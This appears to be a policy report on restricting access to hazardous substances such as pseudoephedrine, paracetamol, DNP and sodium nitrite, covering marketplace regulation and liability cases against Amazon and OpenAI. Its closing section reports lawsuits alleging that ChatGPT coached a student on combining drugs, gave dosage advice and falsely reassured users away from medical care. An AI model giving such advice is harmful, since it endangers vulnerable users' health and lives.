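Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that criminals can use to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, American federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's identity, limit how much each person can buy and record each sale in a log. Many states later connected these logs electronically so sellers could see purchases made elsewhere and refuse a sale that would exceed the limit.

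The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2013 that incidents involving methamphetamine labs fell from roughly 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, after the states and the federal government restricted sales. Incidents then rose to about 15,000 in 2010 as organized groups found ways around the limits and producers changed their methods. Buyers could get around the limits through a series of sales that each complied with the rules. The auditors concluded that electronic logs helped to enforce the caps but had not reduced the number of labs.

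Economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) estimated the effect of the restrictions by comparing states that introduced them at different times. They found about 36% fewer labs but no clear change in methamphetamine use. Large producers in Mexico supplied most of the American market, and when Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine, they switched to other raw materials. American deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose to more than 30,000 in 2021, and many of them also involved opioids.

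The controls still had value, because a home drug lab can burn or poison children and neighbors. But the controls changed where the drug came from far more than how much reached users. A purchase log may deter a lone poisoner, but it is much weaker against a group with money, time and a continuing business.

### When people substitute

The dispute over substitution is about how fixed a person's intention is. Critics of means restriction argue that someone determined to die, or to make a drug, will find another way, so a control changes the method without preventing the harm. Supporters reply that a suicidal crisis often passes and that the next available method may be less dangerous. Each argument can be right about some people. A delay of an hour could have mattered to half the patients in the Oxford interviews, but probably not to the seven who had been considering an overdose for more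 than a week.

The classic evidence against complete substitution comes from household gas. Between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, Britain replaced its poisonous gas supply with a much safer one for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) reported that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while rates rose in most other European countries. Some people may have switched to other methods, but far too few to offset the fall. The pesticide bans described earlier had a similar result.

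It is harder to tell whether paracetamol limits led people to use other methods, because the numbers are smaller. Hawton and colleagues did not estimate substitution. They found a reduction of 17 deaths a quarter, while England and Wales had more than one thousand suicides and undetermined deaths in the same three months. The national total would have looked much the same even if all 17 people had died by another method. That total did not rise after 1998, which is reassuring but does not show whether substitution occurred.

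There was some substitution among painkillers. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* found that ibuprofen overdoses increased after the 1998 law, with little or no effect on deaths. If some of those people would otherwise have taken paracetamol, the switch probably helped them, because ibuprofen is usually less dangerous in overdose. Judging the law by the number of overdoses rather than deaths would make this switch look like a failure instead of a success.

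Cairns and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened in Australia after 2020, when reports of ibuprofen overdoses rose by about 25 a month. But reports about ordinary paracetamol rose by 66 a month, and that increase began in March, three months before the rule, so people avoiding the form that the rule made inconvenient cannot explain it. The pandemic is a more likely cause of much of the increase in reports for both drugs.

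Estimates of how restricting codeine affected the use of other painkillers depend on the data used. Sales figures suggested that Australians bought more paracetamol and ibuprofen after codeine became prescription-only. But *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*, which followed regular codeine users, found that they were taking significantly less of both drugs after 12 months. One likely reason is that many codeine products had also contained one of these painkillers. The extra sales may have gone to occasional codeine users who switched products.

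The same study cites a global review that found substitution common after governments put medicines under stricter control. In the United States, tighter rules on hydrocodone reduced its use but led to more prescriptions for other opioids. Chronic pain and dependence continue after a refusal, and a doctor can prescribe a close alternative at the same appointment. Substitution was greatest with methamphetamine, where demand was lasting and profitable and another supplier was ready. It seems much smaller in impulsive overdoses, when the person may not look for anything else.

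### What the limits cost people in pain

A pharmacy-only rule is more burdensome for people who live far from a pharmacy. Before Sweden's ban, a critic quoted in The Local's *Supermarket paracetamol ban starts on Sunday* argued that it would hardly affect the industry but would hurt rural customers. In a city, the rule may mean only a short walk. Gedeborg wanted to affect normal use as little as possible, and rural customers could still buy soluble forms in supermarkets.

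A prescription rule can also cost money and delay treatment. *Impact of Removing Nonprescription Codeine in Australia* (McCoy, Nielsen and Bruno, 2020) lists concerns about the change, including higher costs, reduced access to care, poorer pain control, and worse physical and mental health for people who could no longer get codeine. Regular users later took less paracetamol and ibuprofen, but this does not show that they were in less pain, because some may have found better treatment while others went without.

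British doctors worried that pack limits on paracetamol would push people toward anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding. Gunnell and colleagues found no increase in hospital admissions for bleeding after 1998, and prescriptions for anti-inflammatory drugs grew only in line with those for other painkillers. They cautioned that wider use of stomach-protecting drugs might have hidden some of the harm.

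Safeguards are hardest to place when a medicine is useful to one group and dangerous to another. The TGA declined to make slow-release paracetamol prescription-only, partly because its presumed users are people with osteoarthritis, most of whom are over 55 and outside the main risk group for overdose. Yet Cairns and colleagues found that more than a third of reported overdoses involved children or adolescents. They attribute this to casual use of a medicine meant for chronic pain, though some of these young people may have taken tablets that an older relative needed. In those cases, a prescription rule would make the relative book an appointment but leave the tablets in the home. Smaller packs would leave fewer tablets within a teenager's reach, but the relative would have to go to the pharmacy more often.

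## Carrying sale controls over to online marketplaces

A pharmacist can see the customer, ask what a product is for, check photo ID and refuse the sale. A shop also limits access without anyone planning it, because it closes at night, customers have to travel to it, and its owner chooses what to stock. An online marketplace, a website where outside sellers offer goods to the public, has almost none of these limits. The operator may never handle the product, the seller may be abroad, and a person in crisis can place an order at night.

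Online marketplaces keep better records than shops. They can compare an order with the same customer's purchases from other sellers, while a shop assistant knows only regular customers. But marketplaces miss many of the signs that shops rely on. The Home Office gives British sellers ten warning signs, and an order form reveals about four of them: an unusual amount, a strange combination of products, an odd delivery request and a customer who is not the usual type. The form can't show nervousness or a preference for cash. The other signs, such as reluctance to explain a purchase, can appear only if the marketplace questions the customer.

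Lawmakers have replaced parts of the counter sale one at a time, and the replacements cover different substances.

| At the counter | Replacement online in Britain | Substances covered |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a worrying customer | The marketplace looks for suspicious orders and reports them | Regulated and reportable substances |
| Staff check a business buyer's identity | The buyer can send a photo of an identity document | Regulated explosives precursors |
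| Staff hand the product to an adult | Sellers may not deliver to homes or lockers | Listed corrosives |
| The owner decides what to stock | Marketplaces remove listings voluntarily | Pure sodium nitrite, among others |

### Britain's duties for marketplaces

Online marketplaces in Britain have had their own duties since October 1, 2023, when *The Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* took effect. The Regulations define an online marketplace as any software through which people other than its operator can sell goods. This definition covers apps as well as a retailer's own website if outside firms can also sell there.

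Regulation 5 requires the operator to take "all reasonably practicable measures" to tell its sellers about the law on regulated and reportable substances and the penalties for breaking it. The operator must make the same effort to identify suspicious transactions, including ones that a seller has only proposed, and report them. An operator that waits for someone to complain would probably not meet this standard.

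The operator must report a transaction within 24 hours of coming to believe that it is suspicious. The report must include any information the operator holds that could help the Home Office identify both the customer and the seller, whereas a shop reports only its customer. The wider report makes sense for a marketplace because the seller may be the source of the danger, and only the operator can see a pattern across dozens of ordinary-looking orders.

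Regulation 5 does not require the operator to check the buyer's identity, remove a listing or hold a parcel. These omissions matter most when the buyer is in crisis, because a report sent just before the deadline may reach an official after the product has been delivered. An operator that wants to prevent the harm has to cancel the order as well as report it.

The penalties are also weaker for marketplaces than for sellers, who risk prison if they fail to report. A marketplace's duty comes from the Regulations rather than directly from the Poisons Act, so a lower penalty seems to apply. Under the Home Office guidance, this is a fine of up to £2,500, plus up to £20 for each day the breach continues after conviction. Bad publicity would matter far more to a large company than the fine.

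Other parts of the 2023 Regulations apply both online and in shops. A seller must tell business customers in writing that a substance is regulated or reportable. Before supplying a regulated explosives precursor, but not a regulated poison, the seller must also obtain the business's name and address, a photo identity document, a statement of its trade and any tax registration number. The seller must then judge whether the purchase fits the trade. Sellers keep these records for 18 months and can rely on them for repeat orders during that time. This check works well online because the customer can email a photo of the document.

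Employers must brief workers before they help to sell listed substances. In a letter to a coroner, the Home Office (2025) said that sellers of reportable substances must now be able to show that their staff know which products are on the list. But in a marketplace, the workers who pack an order may see only a product code, so a reminder about listed products has to be built into the ordering system.

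A British coroner has criticized the official guidance for offering too little to people who sell through marketplaces. According to the coroner's report (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the guidance has no specific advice or suggested training on one-off purchases by members of the public who may intend to harm themselves. The guidance's warning signs mostly describe odd customer behavior, which a seller has little chance to observe in a single online order.

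In March 2026 the Home Office invited businesses that make, supply or sell regulated chemicals to take part in research on how the 2023 changes were working. It had stopped recruiting by July. Businesses can describe the cost of the checks and how clear the rules are, but they rarely learn what a customer did with a product. To find out whether the rules prevent injuries, the Home Office would also need records from hospitals and coroners.

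### Checks at delivery

Britain has gone further with corrosive products, after a series of acid attacks. The Offensive Weapons Act 2019 makes it a crime to sell listed corrosives to anyone under 18. If the sale is not face to face, the seller also may not deliver the product to a home or a locker. Business Companion explains that lockers make it hard to check a customer's age at collection.

Under these rules, householders can order the listed drain cleaners online but must collect them in person, so a member of staff still sees the customer. A sole trader who works from home can still receive a delivery there, because the ban covers only premises used solely as a residence. Sellers must label every package to show that it contains a corrosive product and that the courier may give it only to an adult.

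Because British courts can rarely reach sellers outside the United Kingdom, the Act also places a duty on the companies that deliver their goods. A company that has agreed to deliver goods for an overseas seller, and knows that they include corrosives, commits an offence if it hands them to someone under 18. This knowledge requirement makes the duty of little use when a parcel's contents are unclear.

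An age check cannot identify an adult who plans an attack or is thinking of self-harm. The ban on home delivery may help a little more, because the buyer has to travel and meet another person. Neither rule applies to poisons that are not listed corrosives, and a seller may lawfully send such a poison to a home address if it is only reportable.

Before these age limits became law, the government persuaded many retailers to adopt them voluntarily. The scheme showed that shops could train staff and set up till alerts without much trouble, which would have made the law easier to defend.

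### European rules

EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying restricted explosives precursors, although a member state can license them to buy some up to a set strength. Professional buyers must prove their identity and state their trade and the intended use. As in Britain, sellers must keep the records for 18 months and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

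Under the EU law, marketplaces must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and must tell their sellers about the law. They must also take measures to help ensure that sellers check their buyers, which regulation 5 does not require. This duty makes it harder for an operator to claim that identity checks are someone else's responsibility. But the EU law is aimed at bomb-making, and its lists include neither DNP nor sodium nitrite, the two substances with the most informative recent histories.

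The EU's Digital Services Act fills part of the gap because it regulates marketplaces whatever they sell. Unless it is run by a small company, a marketplace must collect traders' identity and contact details and try to verify them before the traders can sell to consumers. If it learns that a trader has sold an illegal product, it must contact everyone who bought the product in the previous six months and whose details it has. This could prevent a poisoning if the buyer still has the product, but the message would often come too late for someone who bought it during a crisis. The duty to contact buyers also applies only to illegal products, and many hazardous substances are legal to sell.

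### DNP: a clear line for sellers

DNP (2,4-dinitrophenol) is an industrial chemical once used in dyes and explosives. American doctors prescribed it for weight loss in the 1930s, until deaths and cases of blindness led the government to force it off the medicines market in 1938. Online sellers later revived the trade, and in 2015 the police organization Interpol issued a global warning about it. Anyone who has taken DNP needs emergency treatment, even if they feel well.

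Most people who buy DNP want to lose weight, and some have an eating disorder. They resemble the man with bromism more than a person who intends to die, because they expect the product to improve their body and have misjudged the danger. A clear warning might stop some of them, but it may not be enough for someone with an eating disorder.

Before 2023, British prosecutors had to rely on laws that were not written for the DNP trade. Selling DNP as food was illegal, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant people to eat it. In 2018, a jury convicted an online seller of manslaughter over a student's death in 2015. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and a second jury convicted him in 2020. That verdict came five years after the death and placed no restrictions on other sellers.

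On October 1, 2023, Britain made DNP a regulated poison at any strength, so members of the public now need a licence for it. Wanting to lose weight would not qualify someone for one, so the change is close to a ban for consumers.

The new status also makes the marketplace's job much easier, because an operator can search for DNP by name and remove every listing aimed at the public without judging any customer's state of mind. The government's announcement, *New measures targeting bomb-making materials come into force* (2023), describes officials working with marketplaces to find and remove potentially unlawful listings of this kind.

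In the same announcement, the security minister Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of young people had died because criminals sold DNP and similar chemicals. He gave no yearly figures, so his statement cannot be a baseline for measuring the change's effect. A fair test would compare deaths and poison-center inquiries before and after October 2023, but a small number of deaths each year would make it hard to tell a real fall from chance.

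One drawback of the change is that someone who becomes ill after taking DNP may hesitate to tell a doctor what they took, because owning it without a licence is now a crime. Emergency services could reduce this risk by promising that patients who ask for help will not be prosecuted for possession.

### Sodium nitrite in Britain

Sodium nitrite preserves meat and has industrial uses. In Britain it is a reportable poison, so anyone can buy it without a licence.

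The best British evidence on deaths comes from the main laboratory that tests for these poisonings. According to BMJ Group's *Disproportionately high number of cases among Gen Z, Millennials, and males*, coroners, pathologists and police sent the laboratory samples from 201 suspected poisonings in the UK, Ireland and Gibraltar between March 2019 and August 2024. Ireland was one of the main sources. Researchers had permission to analyze 164 of the cases. The average age was 28, and there were about twice as many men as women.

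Cases rose substantially after 2019, but the laboratory first received samples for this test that year, so part of the increase may reflect greater awareness among coroners. The researchers think the true number is considerably higher than 201 because testing is not routine. The period includes only the first eleven months of the 2023 Regulations. The published summary does not compare the months before and after they took effect, so it cannot show whether the marketplace duties made any difference.

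Responsibility within government has been unclear. According to another report from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, the Home Office told an inquest that the Poisons Act exists to control explosives precursors and poisons and to detect terrorists, and that preventing suicide falls to the health department. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) told a different coroner that responsibility for his concerns about online sales lay with another organization, and noted that the coroner had also written to the Home Office. Both departments may have described their formal duties correctly, but their statements left nobody in charge of the sale.

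The Home Office's position is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of DNP. The minister argued for making DNP a regulated poison partly because people had died after taking it, although they were not victims of terrorism. Evidently the government can choose to use the Act to stop buyers from harming themselves.

Officials did take other steps. The Department of Health and Social Care (2023) told a coroner that the group it leads on emerging suicide methods had more than 30 actions under way by late 2023, including work on suppliers. The Home Office (2025) reported that its officials had approached selected platforms and retailers individually and encouraged them to stop selling the pure product to the public. Departments held a workshop on further options in June 2025. In March 2026, Jarvis wrote that departments had not yet decided which body should lead any further regulation. He added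 that Border Force officers had received guidance on intercepting suspect parcels.

Bereaved families want the government to move faster. In a report with the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a group of families and survivors called for better regulation of the substance and asked the prime minister for a public inquiry.

Jarvis objected to a licence partly because it would burden lawful users, but that burden would be smaller if the rule covered only the concentrated form. British food law already requires sellers to dilute nitrite that they label for food use, so a home cook who cures meat has no need for the pure chemical. Several other substances are regulated above a set strength and only reportable below it. The Home Office likewise asks marketplaces to remove the pure product but not the diluted one. Parliament could turn that request into a ban on consumer sales without making it an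 offence to buy.

The laboratory study also recommends that ambulances carry an antidote. This would help patients wherever they bought the product, including from sellers that no British rule can reach.

### Sodium nitrite in the United States

American marketplaces acted before Congress did. Capitol Releases, which collects statements from members of Congress, reports that several began removing listings after an outcry from lawmakers and victims' families. Lori Trahan, the House sponsor of a proposed ban, said in a speech recorded by Vote Smart that many websites eventually removed their listings or limited sales to businesses with a proven use. The timing and rules varied between websites. Families have sued over earlier sales in cases including Scott v. Amazon.

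A voluntary removal can take effect in a day and has no legal consequences for the buyer. But each company decides for itself, can change its mind, and has no power over its competitors. Trahan argued that this left dishonest sellers free to set up their own websites, since no federal law prohibited the sales.

The House and Senate have now each passed a ban, but in separate bills. The House passed its version by 378 votes to 42 on April 29, 2025, according to The Lobby's *Youth Poisoning Protection Act*. The Senate passed its bill, the *Youth Poisoning Prevention Act* (2026), on August 3, 2026. A September copy of the legislative record on OurCongress lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not yet acted on it. One chamber has to pass the other's bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or supporters will have to start again.

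*Duckworth-Led Bipartisan Legislation to Prevent Youth Suicide Passes Senate* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a bill that would ban concentrated sodium nitrite as a hazardous consumer product 90 days after enactment. The bill is not yet law, though some of the supporters quoted describe it as if it were. Commercial and industrial buyers could still obtain the concentrated product, and the bill exempts certain foods, medicines, medical devices and cosmetics. Duckworth's office says the concentrated product has no recognized household use. If that is right, the ban would barely affect ordinary buyers.

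The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household products, would enforce the ban. It can also ban a product through its own rulemaking, but must first find that the product poses an unreasonable risk and that no feasible safety standard would protect the public. The bill would impose the ban without that rulemaking.

States can pass their own laws. In 2024 Colorado allowed only businesses to buy the concentrated product and required sellers to verify buyers and keep records. Such a law can bind a national marketplace on orders sent to that state, but it works best if the marketplace applies the same rule everywhere. The federal INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume third-party sellers. This helps investigators trace a seller but does not address whether the product should be on sale.

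Duckworth's office says that poison-center records show a sharp increase since 2017 in young adults swallowing the substance with suicidal intent, and that deaths are still rising each year, but it gives no annual numbers. If deaths did keep rising after the large marketplaces acted, voluntary removal was not enough to reverse the trend, though it may have slowed it. Researchers could test the effect of removal by comparing deaths with the dates each marketplace stopped selling the substance, if investigators recorded where each person bought it.

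### Enforcement and overseas sellers

Sellers based abroad are the hardest part of the problem because, as Jarvis noted, they make most of the harmful sales. Their share could be large because the requests to British retailers worked. But the trade could equally have been mostly foreign from the start, in which case removing domestic listings protected few people.

Regulation 5 partly addresses the problem of overseas sellers by placing duties on the marketplace as well as the seller. If the marketplace's operator has a business in Britain, officials can hold it responsible even when the seller is in another country. They have no British operator to hold responsible when an overseas seller runs its own website.

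Police in different countries can still cooperate to prosecute sellers, but this takes time. Canadian police arrested one cross-border seller in May 2023, and he pleaded guilty three years later (HNGN, 2026). He had sent about 1,200 packages to more than 40 countries. HNGN links him to 79 deaths in Britain, while the earlier statement on Capitol Releases gives at least 88. The figures may differ because a link between a purchase and a death does not prove that the product caused it. The prosecution stopped a dangerous seller and may deter others, but it came after the harm had occurred.

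Officials can make test purchases to check whether sellers follow the law before anyone is hurt. These work well where the law is clear about which sales are illegal. If a seller sends DNP to a person without a licence, or a listed corrosive to a private home, the parcel is strong evidence of an offence.

Compliance is much harder to test for reportable substances because an ordinary sale is legal. An inspector would have to place an order with several warning signs and check whether the Home Office received a report within 24 hours. A seller who sent no report could argue that the signs were too weak to justify suspicion, which would often be reasonable for a single small order.

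The number of reports would not show whether reporting works either. A marketplace could send thousands to protect itself, most of them about gardeners and hobbyists, or send very few because its software did not screen purchases. Jarvis's letter gives no figures for reports, test purchases or intercepted parcels. The most useful figure would be the share of reports that led someone to stop a parcel or check on a buyer's safety.

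## Whom the law holds responsible: sellers and AI developers

American courts are deciding whether a company must pay when someone dies or falls ill after buying a poison from it or following its chatbot's advice. The cases against sellers are further along than those against AI developers. The highest courts of at least two states have ruled in cases against sellers.

### Scott v. Amazon

Four people aged 17 to 27 bought sodium nitrite on Amazon in 2020 and 2021 and died by suicide. Their families sued, and the Washington Supreme Court decided *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* on February 19, 2026. The families accuse Amazon of negligence under the state's product liability act. They allege that it sold a pure industrial chemical with no household use to anyone, without checking ages, although bereaved parents had told it about such deaths as early as 2018. They also allege that it deleted customer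 reviews describing the danger. According to the complaints, all four later sought help or otherwise showed that they wanted to survive.

These allegations are unproven. Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits before anyone had heard evidence. At that stage, judges assume everything in the complaint is true and dismiss the case only if no facts consistent with the complaint would justify compensation.

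The Washington Court of Appeals ruled for Amazon in 2024. It accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care but held that suicide was a superseding cause, a new and independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. This rule came from a 1930 case in which a taxi injured a man who later died by suicide. His widow could win only by showing that the injuries had left him unable to understand or control what he was doing. The appeals court recognized one other exception, for defendants with a special relationship to the person who died, and found that Amazon had no such relationship.

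The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It read the 1930 case as one in which no one would reasonably have expected the defendant's carelessness to lead to suicide. It found a closer comparison in a 1971 case about a hospital that knew a patient was at risk of suicide and therefore had to guard against it. The families say Amazon had similar knowledge. If it did, suicide was the danger that required Amazon to take care, so it cannot automatically excuse the company.

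The comparison has a weakness, because the hospital knew about one patient, while Amazon knew at most that some of its buyers were at risk. A marketplace usually can't tell which order comes from a person in crisis, so it can't watch over that person as a hospital can, but it can change the terms of sale for everyone.

The ruling establishes that Amazon has a duty of reasonable care. A jury would decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of the sales, whether Amazon took reasonable care, and whether any failure contributed to the deaths. Justice Mungia would have gone further and abolished the old rule. He argued that people who end their lives act under the pressure of severe pain, so the law should not call the act voluntary. He added that since 1973 Washington has reduced compensation in proportion to a claimant's own fault instead of refusing it. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with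 abolishing the old rule, but wanted juries to decide case by case whether a suicide was a superseding cause.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon argued that the 1981 product liability act froze the law as it stood then, including the 1930 rule. The court replied that it had often used newer cases to interpret the act and that the 1930 rule did not cover these facts anyway. Amazon also argued that a seller has no duty to protect people from an obvious or known danger. The court answered that Amazon could raise the buyers' misuse as a defense at trial, but that misuse did not remove the duty.

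Amazon's practical objection is harder to answer. It saw no principled way to decide how many cases of misuse should make a retailer stop selling a product. It warned that a single report might be enough, and that juries would then decide which well-made products shops could sell. The justices replied that Amazon was overstating the ruling, which only lets the lawsuits continue. That is true, but it leaves the threshold to be decided later. Amazon allegedly had years of warnings, so a verdict against it would give little guidance to a shop that had received two complaints.

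In its *Amicus Curiae Brief*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Amazon. The families relied partly on negligent entrustment, the rule against handing a dangerous object to someone likely to misuse it. The Chamber argued that this rule concerns a specific person, such as a visibly drunk driver who borrows a car. It said a duty to investigate every customer would be much heavier, especially for an online retailer that never sees them, and would lead to false positives and more lawsuits. Mungia disagreed because he thought a seller can have reason to know that buyers are vulnerable without observing them.

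EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also submitted a brief, argued that Amazon's extensive tracking of its customers contradicted its claim that it could not know who was vulnerable. Tracking might help identify vulnerable customers, but it would also raise many false alarms, and searching customers' browsing for signs of despair would seriously intrude on their privacy.

Amazon had a simpler option: it could refuse to sell the pure product to all consumers, which would not require judging anyone's state of mind. Halverson (2026) reported in The Seattle Times that Amazon limited concentrated forms to business buyers in 2022 and had prohibited those forms by November 2025. American courts generally do not accept a later precaution as proof of earlier negligence, but these changes make it harder to argue that a safer policy was impractical. Amazon says that customer safety is a top priority and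 that people can misuse many products.

### Recommendations and warnings

The families also allege that Amazon's recommendation system directed people who viewed the chemical to related items that made the danger worse. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), the appeals court found this jarring but did not consider it a misrepresentation under existing law.

Chief Justice Steven González took the families' claim about Amazon's recommendations more seriously in a separate opinion. He wrote that "algorithms are not neutral", because Amazon had created its own to sell more products, and he saw no difference between recommending items together online and placing them together on a shelf. He thought that if the families prove this claim, a jury could find that Amazon acted recklessly or even intentionally. His opinion does not bind other courts, but the reasoning could extend to an AI developer,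 which also builds the system that determines what a user sees.

Three weeks later, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, followed the state ruling and revived a lawsuit by two other families, *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). The judges concluded that Washington law does not require the product to be defective, which removed one of the industry's main defenses in that state. They also thought a jury should decide whether a fuller warning about the chemical's effects would have dissuaded one of the buyers. The decision is generally not a precedent, and the judges expressed no view on whether the families would win.

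The claim about deleted reviews was not revived. The trial judge had held that it was blocked by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many claims over what other people post, and the families did not challenge that part of his decision. An online retailer can therefore face a negligence trial over a sale while remaining protected from claims about the warnings it removed.

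Halverson counted at least ten lawsuits against Amazon on behalf of 28 families. The first goes back to King County Superior Court for trial.

### Different answers in other states

The Alabama Supreme Court has reached the opposite conclusion. Fisher (2026), in *No liability for selling preservative*, reported on December 3 that families of people who used the same chemical to end their lives cannot sue over those deaths against an Alabama company that once sold it.

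Less than a month earlier, the same court was reported to have upheld a $900,000 verdict against Walmart over an underage alcohol sale that preceded a fatal crash (Blevins, 2026, *Alabama Supreme Court upholds $900,000 verdict against Walmart*). An employee had failed to notice that a 20-year-old's license was fake, according to *Walmart fooled by fake ID, must pay $900K in fatal DUI case* (Fisher, 2026). The two cases differ in important ways. Shops are legally barred from selling alcohol to a 20-year-old, but no comparable rule specified which adults the chemical company should refuse. Also, the man who died in the crash was not the one who bought the alcohol.

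Two other 2026 rulings favored sellers. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the seller's law firm, reports that the Georgia Court of Appeals cleared the seller of a herbal product in a wrongful-death case, partly because the evidence did not show that the seller had made it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Express Scripts, Inc. v. Anne Arundel County*, Maryland's highest court refused to treat the misuse of lawful products as a public nuisance, a claim of harm to a whole community.

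A national retailer therefore faces different risks for the same sale depending on the customer's state. Legislatures can set clearer rules, as Washington did in 2025 by limiting sales of concentrated sodium nitrite to verified businesses. Lawsuits are still useful where no legislature has acted, and they can compensate families for harm that occurred before a new law.

### Lawsuits over a chatbot's advice

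Several plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for a poisoning or a medical crisis. On May 12, 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old college student who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son on combining drugs and encouraged him to take a prescription medicine for a side effect of another product (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026).

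The complaint accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures from its ChatGPT-4o model to increase user engagement, PPC Land (2026) reports. If the parents can prove this, their case will no longer depend on one bad answer, because they will have shown that OpenAI knew about a danger and accepted it. They are seeking damages and a pause of ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*.

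OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose* reports that the company says it has withdrawn the model and that nobody should rely on ChatGPT in place of medical care. Withdrawing the model protects later users but is not a defense to a claim about advice given in 2025. The disclaimer is more relevant because a jury could decide that the student should not have relied on a chatbot. It would help OpenAI less if ChatGPT kept encouraging him to rely on it during the conversation.

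A 39-year-old man from Washington State makes a similar claim about medicines. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he says ChatGPT helped him choose them, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it. The timing alone cannot show that the advice made him ill, since a worsening illness may lead a person to consult a chatbot.

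In the Florida medical-advice case, which does not involve a medicine or chemical, a former pastor sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. He claims the chatbot told him to rest at home and wait for eight to ten more episodes before seeing a professional (Quartz, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practicing medicine without authorization (MLex, *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges*, 2026). OpenAI again says that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

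The case is still relevant to hazardous products because false reassurance is as dangerous after a paracetamol overdose as after a blood clot. The remedy for such a mistake is an urgent referral.

Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, on broader grounds. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated June 1, was the first by any state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). It relies on a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida alleges that the company promoted its product as safe while ignoring expert warnings that it could encourage self-harm and violence, 104.1 EZ FM reported.

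One of the families' main difficulties is proving that a particular answer caused a particular death. A state bringing a consumer-protection suit can avoid this by trying to prove that OpenAI misled the public about safety. But such a suit would clarify less about the law on chatbot advice about hazardous products, because OpenAI could lose over its advertising without any court deciding what a chatbot should have told somebody about a medicine.

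### Whether advice counts as a product

American suits over a chatbot's advice have to deal with an old distinction between dangerous objects and dangerous ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools.

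A chatbot has something in common with both. It gives information in words, as the encyclopedia did, but its developer designed the system that produces each answer and can test and change that system. A federal judge in Florida took a middle position in May 2025, when she let a family's case against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026.

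Section 230 may protect developers less than it protects marketplaces, because a chatbot composes its answer instead of displaying another person's post. Developers could still invoke it when a chatbot repeats text from a website. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit described Section 230 as a possible defense to liability but not an immunity from suit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. That case concerned social media, so it doesn't settle how Section 230 applies to AI.

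Plaintiffs must also connect the advice to the injury. The man with bromism could hardly do so without his chat log. A seller's records can show that a sale took place, but a chatbot's reply may be one of many influences on a decision.

An EU directive will make European law clearer by treating software, including AI systems, as a product for strict liability. The deadline for EU countries to adopt it is December 9, 2026. The directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book, so European judges may also have to decide what counts as a chatbot's design and what counts as its advice.

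### Laws that require safeguards in advance

Some governments already require safeguards in chatbots, though their rules focus on self-harm and children.

| Law or code | Chatbots covered | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, from November 2025 | AI companions | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services |
| California's SB 243, from January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services |
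| Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, as passed | Those that search the web or let users share content | Reduce exposure to illegal content, including encouragement of suicide |
| Australia's industry codes, from March 2026 | Services that may produce age-restricted material | Keep self-harm and other restricted material from under-18s |

California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, so it would not normally cover a store's shopping assistant. Companies that operate companion chatbots must publish their protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

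SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law covers only part of the risk. A developer could follow the suicide protocol perfectly and still have its chatbot give an adult who is not suicidal a false answer about eating a cleaning product. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots in October 2025, saying it might amount to a ban on use by minors.

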